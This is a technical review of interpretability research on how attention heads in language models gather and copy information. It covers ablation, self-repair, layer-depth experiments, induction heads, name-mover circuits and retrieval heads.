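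The results show that a probe can read information that the model doesn't rely on at that point, though the model may still use it elsewhere. When Sharma and colleagues removed the probes' directions from L1H0's queries and keys, its attention to the right bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89, depending on how many directions they removed. The same directions therefore seem to help the head find the bracket. The two results may differ because the probes read the output of the last layer, and removing anything there would come too late to affect where L1H0 attends.

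Activation patching pointed to the same head, L1H0. Restoring the clean residual stream at the closing position before L1H0 had no effect, which shows that information about the correct bracket had not yet reached that position. Restoring it after L1H0 always recovered the correct answer, but this was inevitable because nothing after L1H0 brings in information from other positions.

They repeated the experiment on sentences built from a template, in which a verb must agree with its subject despite up to three distracting phrases. In three of four trained models, blocking the verb position from attending to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance. In the fourth, some of the information had already reached the verb position in the first layer, and accuracy collapsed only when they blocked attention in both layers. The same could easily happen in a 32-layer model, where information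 has many more opportunities to move early.

### A necessary head need not be specific to the task

Like noising, ablating a head tests whether the head is necessary. An experimenter can test whether a set of components is sufficient by ablating everything else.

Removing many components at once does some damage whatever they are. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore compare each circuit with a random set that has the same number of heads and MLP sublayers:

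$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without random set} - \text{accuracy without circuit}}{\text{accuracy of intact model}}$$

For example, if a model scores 90% intact, 75% with the random set removed and 30% with the circuit removed, the circuit's necessity is 0.5. Li and Subramani tested circuits for six tasks in five models with two to four billion parameters. Necessity was clearly positive for every task except Boolean logic.

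But when they removed one task's circuit and tested the model on another task, accuracy fell almost as much as when they removed that task's own circuit. The average gap was 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on how they had found the circuits. The circuits overlapped heavily, mostly in their MLP sublayers, so this is weaker evidence about heads. Still, a head can be necessary for a task because the model needs it for almost everything. Testing the same ablation on unrelated tasks would reveal this.

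### Direct effects, total effects and self-repair

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a head does nothing because removing it has little effect. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) explains the problem by separating two measurements. A component's direct effect is how much the model's output changes when the experimenter replaces that component's output and holds all other components at their original values. Ordinary ablation measures the total effect, which also includes the responses of later components.

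A head that acts at an earlier position has no direct effect on the prediction but can have a large total effect. For a head at the final position, the direct effect is roughly what it adds to the correct answer's logit. We might expect the total effect to be at least as large, since ablation also removes the head's output from the input to later layers.

McGrath and colleagues found the opposite in most layers of a 32-layer, seven-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. On 1,209 factual prompts, they ablated whole attention sublayers by resampling their output at the final position. After they ablated attention in layer 18, for example, attention in layer 20 contributed more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect. Late MLP sublayers that normally lower the top answer's score also lowered it less. In the intermediate layers, where these two responses were strongest, they made up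 for about 70% of the lost logit.

Researchers had already seen such backup behaviour in GPT-2 small's name-copying heads and suspected that dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, caused it. But this version of Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general cause.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single heads on ordinary text:

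$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3. Researchers found self-repair in many later-layer heads across several families of models. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it overcompensated, so the prediction improved without the head.

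Part of this comes from the normalisation step before the unembedding, which divides the final vector by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the division enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate for the size of this effect of 30% of a head's direct effect on average. The type of ablation matters here too. For L11H2 in the 12-layer Pythia-160M, the vector became shorter on 91% of the tokens where the head mattered most under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another head in that layer, zero ablation could raise the right token's logit even though the head had been supporting it.

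Another part comes from components that were already counteracting the head. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. With the head removed, the neuron no longer subtracts, so the logit falls by only 0.3 even though no other component has taken over the head's job. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that this kind of opposition is common in intact models. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written, mainly in the first two-thirds of the model. When they removed a layer's contribution from the next layer's input, the next layer could add some of it back, though they caution that this may have a separate cause.

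Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that opposition already present in the intact model accounts for self-repair in general. They studied neurons and other small units in four models that judged statements true or false. Instead of deleting the signal from an important neuron, they changed it in steps. On their scale, *λ* = 1 is the neuron's normal value, *λ* = -1 is its value on the matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. Within this range, a later unit's contribution *E* to the verdict was close to a straight line:

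$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the changed neuron. A negative slope *γ* means that the later unit counteracts the neuron's signal, and does so less as the signal weakens. Of 81 units, 52 had a reliably negative slope and 16 a reliably positive one. Lines fitted at three values of *λ* also predicted the results at values in between. A component that stayed inactive until the signal was nearly gone would not produce a straight line.

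Zero ablation can give later layers a much stronger signal for "false" than a false statement does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron has the value 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. The midpoint is 3 and each unit of *λ* is a change of 1, so the false statement is at *λ* = -1, while setting the neuron to zero puts it at *λ* = -3.

Rushing and Nanda had doubted that self-repair has a single explanation, and the new results don't settle the question. Ahmad and colleagues tested one main task, and chose most of their units because they were linked to words such as "true" and "false". On the sentences about Mary and John, seven of the ten GPT-2 small heads they could test followed the straight line, all with negative slopes, which leaves three unexplained.

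Because of self-repair, experimenters should also ablate heads in groups. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tracked two heads in the same layer of Pythia-14M that attend to the word that settles an ambiguous word's meaning. Early in training, removing both did far more damage than removing either alone, but by the end, removing one did almost as much damage as removing both. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) removed the five strongest induction heads from each of several models and tested the models on repeated random sequences. This eliminated only 3.6% of GPT-2 large's gain from the repetition, and at most 63.7% of any model's gain. In Pythia-2.8B, removing a connected group of 443 of the 1,024 heads eliminated 97.1% of the gain, while removing 443 of the other heads eliminated 2.9%. Removing so many heads at once gives little evidence about which of them produce the gain.

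A more precise test is to stop the other components from responding. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, using the Mary and John sentences again in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In each model, they ablated enough of the heads that fetch the right name to remove a direct contribution of about 0.8 from the logit difference. In the smallest model, the logit difference rose by 0.07. When they held the main compensating heads at their original outputs and repeated the ablation, it fell by 0.73. In the largest model, it fell by 0.58 when the other heads could respond and by 1.02 when the main compensating heads were held fixed. A head whose removal seems to have no effect in a small model may therefore do the same job as one whose removal clearly hurts a large model.

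## At what depth does information reach the position being predicted?

Testing heads one at a time is slow, and self-repair can hide the effect of important heads. Experimenters can narrow the search by disturbing all the earlier tokens from a given layer upwards. If the model still gives the right answer, the necessary information had probably reached the final position before that layer. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, used this approach to argue that transformers first gather information from earlier tokens and then process it internally.

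### Disturbing the earlier tokens

They tested four models with 32 layers each. Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B named the capitals of 194 countries, answered 1,000 questions about short passages from the SQuAD dataset, and summarised 100 news articles. These three were poor at arithmetic, so Llemma-7B, which had extra training in mathematics, did 110 sums of two single-digit numbers and 1,210 sums of three.

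The position making the prediction stays intact while the experimenters change what it can read, in one of four ways:

- Freezing gives every earlier token the vector it had at layer *k* in all later layers, so those layers process it no further.
- Noise replaces the earlier tokens' vectors at layer *k* with random vectors of the same length, or shuffles their components.
- Skipping removes the attention sublayers from layer *k* upwards.
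- Swapping patches in another word's vector from a separate prompt, such as "France" for "Italy" in "What is the capital of Italy?"

Freezing is the weakest test because the final position can still read the frozen vectors in the upper layers, so a correct answer shows only that the earlier tokens needed no more processing. Noise and skipping test whether the final position still needs to read those vectors. The table gives the layer from which each disturbance left performance roughly normal.

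| Task | Freezing | Noise | Skipping attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | About layer 15 | Layers 20 to 25 | Layers 20 to 25 |
| Arithmetic (Llemma-7B) | Layer 16 | Only the top 10% of layers | Never |
| SQuAD | Llama2-7B about layer 20, Yi-6B 25, Mistral-7B 30 | Llama2-7B layers 25 to 27, the others never | Llama2-7B layer 27, the others never |
| Summaries | Llama2-7B about layer 20, Yi-6B in the top layers, Mistral-7B slightly below normal | Yi-6B in the top layers, the others clearly below normal | Much the same as noise |

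In the capitals task, accuracy usually stayed near chance up to a certain layer and then rose sharply. Swapping had a similar threshold. The models answered "Paris" when the swap was made in lower layers, but still answered "Rome" when it was made in the top third. The swap alone can't show that the country had reached the final position by then, because it might have moved only to another token after "Italy". Wiping all the earlier positions at once with noise rules this out, because the models still answered correctly when this was done at about the same depth or higher.

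The results for longer texts are less consistent. Mistral-7B needed nearly all its layers to answer SQuAD questions, and noise made two models' summaries clearly worse. Long outputs are a harder test because small losses at each generated token can add up.

### The arithmetic exception

Arithmetic was the biggest exception, because skipping attention reduced Llemma-7B to chance wherever the skipping began. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz suggest that every token in a sum is critical, so the model has to use attention throughout. But the intervention itself may partly cause the drop. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) found that arithmetic performance collapses when heads can no longer attend to the first token of the prompt. Skipping attention also removes access to that token, and noise overwrites its vector.

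Their own method does less damage. They gave Llama-3-8B, which also has 32 layers, sums of three numbers between 0 and 100. In the lower layers, they replaced each token's vector with its average over other sums with the same token in the same place. In "3 + 4 + 5", the vector for "4" then encodes the number 4 and its place in the sum, but nothing about the 3. The model could still do the sums when they replaced the vectors in the first 15 layers (0 to 14), but failed when they included layer 15.

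In the next experiment, only the final position could attend to the other tokens, and only in layers 15 and 16. From layer 17 on, every position could attend only to itself and the first token. The restricted model still solved 99.5% of the sums that the full model solved. Two layers in the middle third are therefore enough to bring all three numbers to the final position.

The same restriction preserved only 71.0% of Llama-3-8B's correct two-number multiplications and 50.3% of Llama-3.1-8B's, so some calculations need wider access. In the intact model, information may also arrive before layer 15, through routes that the model doesn't need.

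The answer itself seems to form later. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after each layer, a method called the logit lens. In a 32-layer model, the correct sum of two three-digit numbers usually became the top token in layers 23 to 31, most often at layer 28.

### Newer and larger models

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) ran the main later test in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, mostly on Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They also checked other Llama and Qwen models. Their main experiments used only 10 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions. They skipped one layer at all positions up to a random point in the text and measured how much the computation changed at later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect on later positions, except for a few layers at the very top.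 But the second-half layers were as important as earlier ones for the prediction at their own position.

Like freezing, this shows that the model can process later tokens without the upper layers' work on earlier tokens, but it might still normally use that work. Csordás and colleagues came closer to testing this in Llama 3.1 8B by replacing one token's vector at one layer with an average vector that carries no information about the prompt. In an arithmetic example, replacing any token's vector affected the answer up to about the middle of the model, and had little effect after that. So arithmetic may fit the two-phase account after all, at least in this model.

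They also trained linear maps to predict the activations of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which is a good reason to compare models by fractions of their depth.

Another approach avoids interventions and measures how much each head writes. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, start from the final vector and trace the largest contributions back through the network, using a single run of the model. If vectors *z*<sub>1</sub>, *z*<sub>2</sub> and so on add up to *y*, they score each one by how close it is to the sum:

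$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\big(\lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y\rVert_1,\; 0\big)$$

The double bars mean the sum of the absolute values of a vector's components. A vector's importance is its share of the total proximity. If *y* = (3, 1) is the sum of (3, 0) and (0, 1), the two proximities are 4 - 1 = 3 and 4 - 3 = 1, so the importances are 0.75 and 0.25.

On 1,000 sentences of web text, heads in the lower layers of Llama 2-7B made important contributions more often than heads in higher layers. Part of this decline may come from the measure, because the residual stream's norm grows with depth and an output of the same size makes up a smaller share of it. The measurements also cover every position in the text, and much of the activity in the lower layers has no direct connection with the final position.

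### Early gathering at other positions

When a tokeniser splits a word into pieces, attention has to bring the pieces together. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) compared the last piece of a split word with whole-word tokens. In layers 1 and 2, the last piece attended more to the tokens just before it, and in the following layers it attended to them less. When the researchers inserted the last piece's vector from layers 5 to 7 of Llama2-7B into a new prompt, the model could repeat the whole word in 64% of cases.

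In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) traced this merging to individual heads in the same model. They split words that the tokeniser normally keeps whole and paired splits with the same ending, such as "po" + "or" and "err" + "or". They then copied layer 1's attention output at the last piece from the "poor" run into the "error" run. Over 6,409 such pairs, this closed 53% of the gap between the second run and the first word's normal representation. Three heads (L1H24, L1H27 and L1H28) together closed 39%. With ordinary two-word phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", a similar patch closed only 6.2% of the gap. Across twelve models, the merging was concentrated in the first 6% to 30% of the layers.

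Information from larger units of text also passes through an intermediate position. In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (six billion parameters) one labelled example per class, followed by a new text to classify. They used 1,000 test texts from each of four datasets. When they blocked the label words, such as "Positive", from attending to earlier text in the first five layers, the predictions changed considerably. The predictions changed little when they did this in the last five layers, or when they blocked random other words instead. The label words therefore collect information about their examples in the early layers, much as a gather head condenses an entry into a line break.

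The evidence for the second step, from the label words to the final position, is weaker. In the deeper layers (layer 25 onwards in GPT-2 XL), the final position tended to attend most to the label that the model went on to predict, with an AUC of almost 0.8, where 0.5 is chance. This is only a correlation between attention weights and predictions. However, compressing the examples to stored activations at their label words reduced accuracy only slightly, which supports the idea that the final position gets most of its information about the examples from those words.

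### Influential heads during reasoning

Two 2026 studies rank individual heads while a model reasons, and both find the highest-ranked heads mostly in the middle layers. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) tested Qwen2.5-0.5B, a 24-layer model, on 32 arithmetic word problems, running each problem once with a prompt that made the model write out its reasoning and once without. They copied head outputs from the written reasoning into the position where the other run gives its answer, and selected the heads that brought the two runs' predictions closest together.

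Between 70% and 76% of the selected heads were in the middle layers, and layer 14 came up most often. When Dura and colleagues inserted random vectors instead, 60% to 64% were still in the middle layers. Much of the concentration may therefore reflect how sensitive these layers are to any disturbance.

Ablation gives similar results. Zeroing the heads chosen by one of the two selection measures cut accuracy with written reasoning from 65.6% to 0%. Zeroing random heads cut it to 37.5%, and zeroing the heads chosen with random vectors cut it to 12.5%. There were 32 problems, so the difference between 0% and 12.5% is only four problems.

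Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, recorded the size of each head's output at every token that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving 10 GSM8K problems. For each pair of heads, they estimated how much information was available only from the two together, and remained so at the next token, then subtracted a score for the information the two heads share. The heads with the highest results were concentrated in the middle layers, and four other models with 4 to 14 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

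In Gemma 3 12B, removing the highest-scoring heads first lowered accuracy more than removing heads at random, and removing the lowest-scoring heads first lowered it least. This is evidence that the high-scoring heads matter for reasoning. But the score uses only the size of a head's output, so it doesn't show what the head read or from which token.

*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) also finds recoverable information about solutions in the middle to late layers of two models. Its patches replace hidden states at the tokens of the written reasoning, so they don't show which heads put the information there.

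### Why attention maps mislead

Attention maps averaged over heads may not show at which layers a model gathers information. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that most heads in the middle layers attend mainly to the first token. An average could therefore show very little attention to any other token in layers 15 and 16 of Llama-3-8B, even though those layers can bring every number of a sum to the position being predicted.

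Barbero and colleagues argue that models learn to attend to the first token because too much mixing between tokens is harmful. Each attention sublayer adds averages of other tokens' vectors. Over many layers and long texts, this can make the vectors nearly indistinguishable. Attention to the first token slows the mixing because that token's value vector is usually small.

They derive an upper limit on how much one token can influence another. The limit depends on a sum over all routes between the two tokens through the layers, where each route contributes the product of the attention weights along it. In an invented example, a route with two weights of 0.5 contributes 0.25. If the heads shift most of their attention to the first token and each weight falls to 0.1, the route contributes 0.01.

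Researchers tested this in Gemma 7B by changing a single word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best". Without the marker that normally opens the text, the change spread much more strongly to other tokens' vectors, and attention became more even. They also predicted that larger models and models trained on longer texts would attend more to the first token, and confirmed both predictions in the Llama 3.1 family and in models they trained themselves.

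This may explain why arithmetic fails when heads can't attend to the first token. Heads that should be idle then read other tokens and write into the residual stream. Attention maps can still be hard to interpret with the first token left out. Ferrando and Voita found that the first full stop in a text often plays the same role as the first token in Llama 2-7B, even when it belongs to an abbreviation such as "St."

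### From layers to individual heads

If noise from layer 20 upwards leaves an answer intact, the model doesn't need any head above that layer to fetch information from earlier tokens for that task. This still leaves many heads that could matter. Layers 15 and 16 of Llama-3-8B contain 64 heads, and the experiment with sums left all of them working. Heads in lower layers could matter too, because a middle-layer head may depend on what a head such as L1H27 wrote at another position.

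The cut-off also varies with the task and the kind of information. When models recall facts, information about the relation reaches the final position before information about the subject does. In Gandikota and colleagues' experiment, the answer letter appeared at the final position only in layers well above the middle third.

A head's average activity is a poor guide to its role in any one task. Ferrando and Voita found that the heads most important for addition in Llama 2-7B were among the least important on general web text, so averaging activity across ordinary text would miss them, even in the right layers. A few heads were active for addition but not for subtraction, or the reverse.

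## Which heads find and copy text from the context?

Text often repeats itself, so a model can predict the next token by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came after it. An induction head does this with the help of one other head. Researchers have also traced longer chains of heads, in which some find the relevant place in the text and others, often at a different depth, copy the answer.

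### Completing a repeated pair

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N". GPT-2's tokeniser splits "Nathan" into "N" and "athan". After "N" alone, the model predicts common endings such as "athan" and "ancy", but after this prompt it is much more confident of "athan". In the simplest account, two heads produce this result:

1. At "athan", a previous-token head attends one position back, to "N". It writes a vector into the residual stream that marks this position as coming after "N".
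2. At the final "N", an induction head in a later layer has a query that matches positions marked as coming after "N". The key at "athan" contains that mark, so the head attends there.
3. The induction head's value and output matrices convert what it reads at "athan" into a vector that raises the logit for "athan".

This takes two layers because, in the first layer, the key at "athan" contains nothing about the token before it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested this explanation by letting each head blend a token's key with the previous token's key:

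$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here *α* is a number the model learns for each head, and *σ* converts it to a value between 0 and 1. Early in training, transformers with two or more layers suddenly become much better at using earlier text, at the same time as induction heads form. Ordinary one-layer models never show this improvement. With blended keys, one-layer models showed it too, and deeper models improved sooner than usual.

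Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must raise the attended token's logit (copying). Because the tokens are random, the head can't be relying on a phrase the model saw in training.

The evidence that models depend on these heads is strongest for small models. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In small models without MLP sublayers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of this gain. For their larger models, with up to 13 billion parameters, they had only correlational evidence.

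*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) adds causal evidence from models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The models had to learn the pattern in synthetic token sequences from the prompt alone. Zeroing all the induction heads reduced the two smaller models to chance performance and severely impaired the largest, while zeroing the same number of other heads had little or no effect. The earlier experiment on repeated sequences removed only the five strongest induction heads, leaving others that can still perform the same function.

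The simple account is incomplete even for a two-layer model. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues explained 48.6% of the effect of their model's two induction heads after allowing for heads that attend to their own position. Letting the induction heads match on the last three tokens instead of one raised this to 55.2%. One of the induction heads, L1H5, also copies without matching. It seems to raise the probability of any earlier token that tends to recur, such as part of a name, whatever came before it. Including the paths needed for this raised the total to 73.5%.

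In larger models, some induction heads also match text that is similar but not identical. Olsson and colleagues describe three induction heads in a 40-layer model. One in layer 21 repeats text literally. One in layer 7 helps translate between English, French and German by attending to the word whose translation should come next. One in layer 26 handles lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. About 65% of its attention goes to earlier lines of the same type. All three heads also pass the test on random tokens. Because the examples are hand-picked, they show what an induction head can do, but not how much of a large model's use of context comes from such heads.

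Layers 21 and 26 are in the middle third of that model, while layer 7 is well below it. In GPT-2 small, induction begins in the middle third. In *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023) tested a version of the model on repeated passages from spoken stories. Attention to the word after an earlier occurrence of the current word rose sharply in the sixth of the 12 layers (layer 5, counting from zero) and continued to the last.

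They also asked 100 people to predict words in the same passages. The model and the people did about equally well on the first reading, but the model was nearly perfect by the second, while the people improved slowly. The researchers then biased the sixth layer's attention scores towards recent words, tuning the bias to match the human results on one passage. On other passages, the model's recall of repeated text fell towards the human level, while its predictions on the first reading barely changed. Changing one middle layer can therefore weaken verbatim recall, although the bias affected every head in that layer.

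### Choosing between two names

To complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model has to find the name that occurs only once. Copying the word that followed the earlier "John" would give "went". GPT-2 small gives the correct name a higher score than the repeated one in 99.3% of such sentences. Wang and colleagues traced how it does this by working backward from the output, using path patching to swap in activations from sentences with three unrelated names.

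Wang and colleagues began with the heads that act directly on the logits. Patching L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 greatly reduced the model's preference for "Mary". These name-mover heads attend to "Mary" from the final position and copy it. To check that the heads copy names in general, they applied each head's value and output matrices to the vectors for other names. The input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

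To find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John", Wang and colleagues patched the inputs to the name movers' queries. They identified four heads, L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10, that attend from the final position to the second "John". Without the signal from these heads, the name movers attend more to the first "John". Wang and colleagues call these four heads S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, "John".

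The signal could identify the name to avoid or the position to avoid. To separate these, the researchers patched in the S-inhibition heads' outputs from altered sentences. With unrelated names in the same arrangement, only the position information was still right, and the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When they swapped the first two names, the name information was right but the position was wrong, and the logit difference fell to -0.99, so the model now preferred "John". A simple sum fits all six combinations they tried, with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference:

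$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

*S*<sub>pos</sub> is 1 when the position is right and -1 when it is reversed. *S*<sub>tok</sub> is 1 when the name is right, -1 when it is reversed, and 0 when it is replaced with an unrelated name. Position matters more than twice as much as the name.

The S-inhibition heads never attend directly to the first "John", so they must get its position from heads that acted earlier, at the second "John". Path patching revealed two groups of these earlier heads. Duplicate-token heads attend straight back to the first "John", and induction heads attend to the word after it, "went", with the help of previous-token heads. In this circuit, the induction heads mainly supply the location of the earlier "John" rather than predicting that "went" comes next.

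| Heads | Where they act and what they read | What they contribute | Depth (12 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token: L0H1, L3H0 | At the second "John", read the first | Position of the earlier "John" | Early |
| Previous-token: L2H2, L4H11 | At "went", read the first "John" | A mark that the induction heads match | Early and lower middle |
| Induction: L5H5, L6H9 | At the second "John", read "went" | Position of the earlier "John" | Middle |
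| S-inhibition: L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | At the final position, read the second "John" | Steer the name movers away from "John" | Top of the middle third and just above |
| Name-mover: L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | At the final position, read "Mary" | Raise the score for "Mary" | Late |
| Negative name-mover: L10H7, L11H10 | At the final position, read "Mary" | Lower the score for "Mary" | Late |
| Backup name-mover: eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | At the final position, mostly read the names | Support "Mary" when the name movers are missing | Late |

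The middle-layer heads in this circuit identify the name to avoid, and the answer reaches the final position only in the last third of the model.

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads when they removed all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had changed their contributions, and even L10H7, which normally lowers the score for "Mary", now raised it. They picked as backups the eight strongest heads that had no other role in the circuit. Four behave much like name movers in the intact model, but the others read different names or copy both, so "backup" describes their effect after the removal better than it describes any shared function.

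The full circuit has 26 heads, including three that are not in the table and have less clear-cut attention patterns. When Wang and colleagues replaced all other heads with averages from sentences with three unrelated names, the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. A harder test removes the same heads from both the circuit and the full model, then compares their logit differences. These still agreed when random sets or whole classes of heads were removed. But a search for the worst case found sets whose removal left them as much as 3.09 apart, almost the size of the original logit difference. The circuit is a good account of how the intact model usually behaves, but it omits components that can perform the same functions.

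Because the model relies on finding the repeated name, mentioning Mary a second time should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence about John instead lowered the error rate to 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors.

### Picking a letter in a multiple-choice test

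In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for a similar circuit in Chinchilla 70B, which is several hundred times as large and has 80 layers with 64 heads each. They gave it MMLU questions with four answers labelled A to D and studied how it gets from the right answer's text to its letter. The seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla scores 26% when it has to give the letter, about the same as guessing.

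The researchers first measured how much each component adds directly to the right letter's logit. They selected 32 heads and 13 MLP sublayers that together account for 80% of the positive contributions. When they patched the outputs of all 45 components from one question into another with a different right letter, they recovered most of the model's accuracy on the first question's answer.

The most important of these are the correct-letter heads, such as L40H62, which attend from the final position to the right letter and copy it. Their attention has to depend on which answer is right, but the letter "B" can't contain information about answer B's text, because that text comes after it. Path patching into their queries traced this information to earlier heads. L24H18 had by far the most consistent effect, and it attends from the final position to the last tokens of the right answer's text.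 L19H51 and L26H20 have similar attention patterns, and Lieberum and colleagues call all three content gatherers. L24H18 adds little to the logits directly but has a large total effect, as we would expect from a head that acts through other heads.

The middle third of an 80-layer model runs from about layer 27 to layer 53. The content gatherers are just below this range, and L40H62 is in the middle of it. As in GPT-2 small, some heads locate the answer before others copy it, but here both steps happen at a shallower relative depth. Later amplification heads attend to the last few tokens of the prompt, and Lieberum and colleagues hypothesize that these heads strengthen an answer that is already there.

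Their evidence for the content gatherers is preliminary, and they didn't study how these heads recognise the right answer. They tested the correct-letter heads more closely. The parts of the queries and keys that distinguish the letters fit into three dimensions without reducing performance. The heads seem to combine general information about list position, such as "first item" or "second item", with something specific to A, B, C and D, because patching the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the loss when the labels were random capital letters.

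When the right answer was B, patching almost any of the 45 components on its own lowered the right letter's score, which remains unexplained. Self-repair may be part of the reason. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that it contributes to other puzzling results with single components.

### Copying from long documents

The studies of names and letters each began with one task and traced a chain of heads. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, instead searched every head for one behaviour, copying from a long text. They used a needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a sentence in an unrelated document and asks a question that only this sentence answers. In one example, the hidden sentence is that the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park.

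A head copies a token, by their definition, if the token it attends to most is in the needle and is the same as the token the model is generating. If *k* is the set of tokens in the needle and *g<sub>h</sub>* is the set that head *h* copies, the head's retrieval score is

$$\text{retrieval score} = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model, with documents of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at ten different depths. They call a head a retrieval head if its average is above 0.1.

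Only 3% to 6% of heads passed this threshold in models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 families, and 45% to 73% scored zero. The strongest heads copied something in every test. A version of Llama-2-7B trained on longer texts had 12 of these heads, and Yi-6B-200K had 36. Weaker heads were active only for certain tokens or documents.

Masking the 50 top-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, brought every model's needle score below 50 out of 100. Masking 50 random heads lowered scores much less. With only the strongest heads masked, a model might mention the sandwich but omit the park. With more heads masked, it gave a fluent but false answer, such as going to the beach.

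Retrieval heads also mattered in more realistic tasks. On questions about recent news articles, masking them lowered Mistral-7B-Instruct's F1 score, a measure of overlap with the right answer, by as much as 23.1%, while masking random heads had no significant effect. Masking retrieval heads also hurt the model's performance when it wrote out its reasoning, but made little difference when it answered directly. This makes sense if written reasoning requires the model to refer back to the question and its own earlier steps.

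The score measures only literal copying. L24H18 would score zero in the multiple-choice task because it attends to the answer's text while the model outputs a letter. The S-inhibition heads would also score zero. Retrieval heads are therefore only some of the heads that gather information from a text, and the definition does not restrict them to the middle layers.

The scores also depend on the model. A model and its fine-tuned versions have nearly the same retrieval heads, with correlations above 0.8 between their scores, whereas scores in different families correlate at less than 0.1. The low correlation between families is weak evidence that they work differently, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, and two models with equivalent heads in a different order could also have a low correlation.

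### Retrieval heads change from token to token

An average over hundreds of tests may hide changes within a single answer. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, applied the same definition separately to each generated token. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads copied at each token, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads copied at least once.

Lin and colleagues compared sets of heads using Jaccard similarity, the number of heads two sets share divided by the number of distinct heads across both. The sets of active heads at one token and the next had an average similarity of only 0.28. The similarity between the active heads and the 20 heads with the highest average scores was 0.35. It fell to 0.12 when the researchers enlarged this fixed set to 100 heads, and they concluded that the active heads do not simply vary within a slightly larger group.

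But most of the active heads probably are in the top 100. If all 13 were, the similarity would be 13/100, or 0.13, which is the maximum possible. The measured value was 0.1236, so about 12 of the 13 must have been in the top 100 at a typical step. So the active heads change from token to token, but they nearly always come from the same tenth of the model's heads.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether it matters which heads are active at a given step. They ran the model once to find which heads were copying, masked those heads, and generated the token again. This did far more damage than masking the same average number of top-scoring or random heads. The comparison favours the active heads, because the team chose them using the token the model was about to output, but it still shows that other heads can't fully replace them. As the researchers masked more active heads, some heads with high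 average scores began copying instead, but accuracy still fell from 100% to zero with 20 masked.

They found that the model's final hidden state correlates strongly with which heads will copy at later steps (0.93 for the next token and 0.92 for the one after), and they interpret this as planning. A simpler possible explanation is that when a model is partway through copying a sentence, its place in the sentence largely determines what it will copy next.

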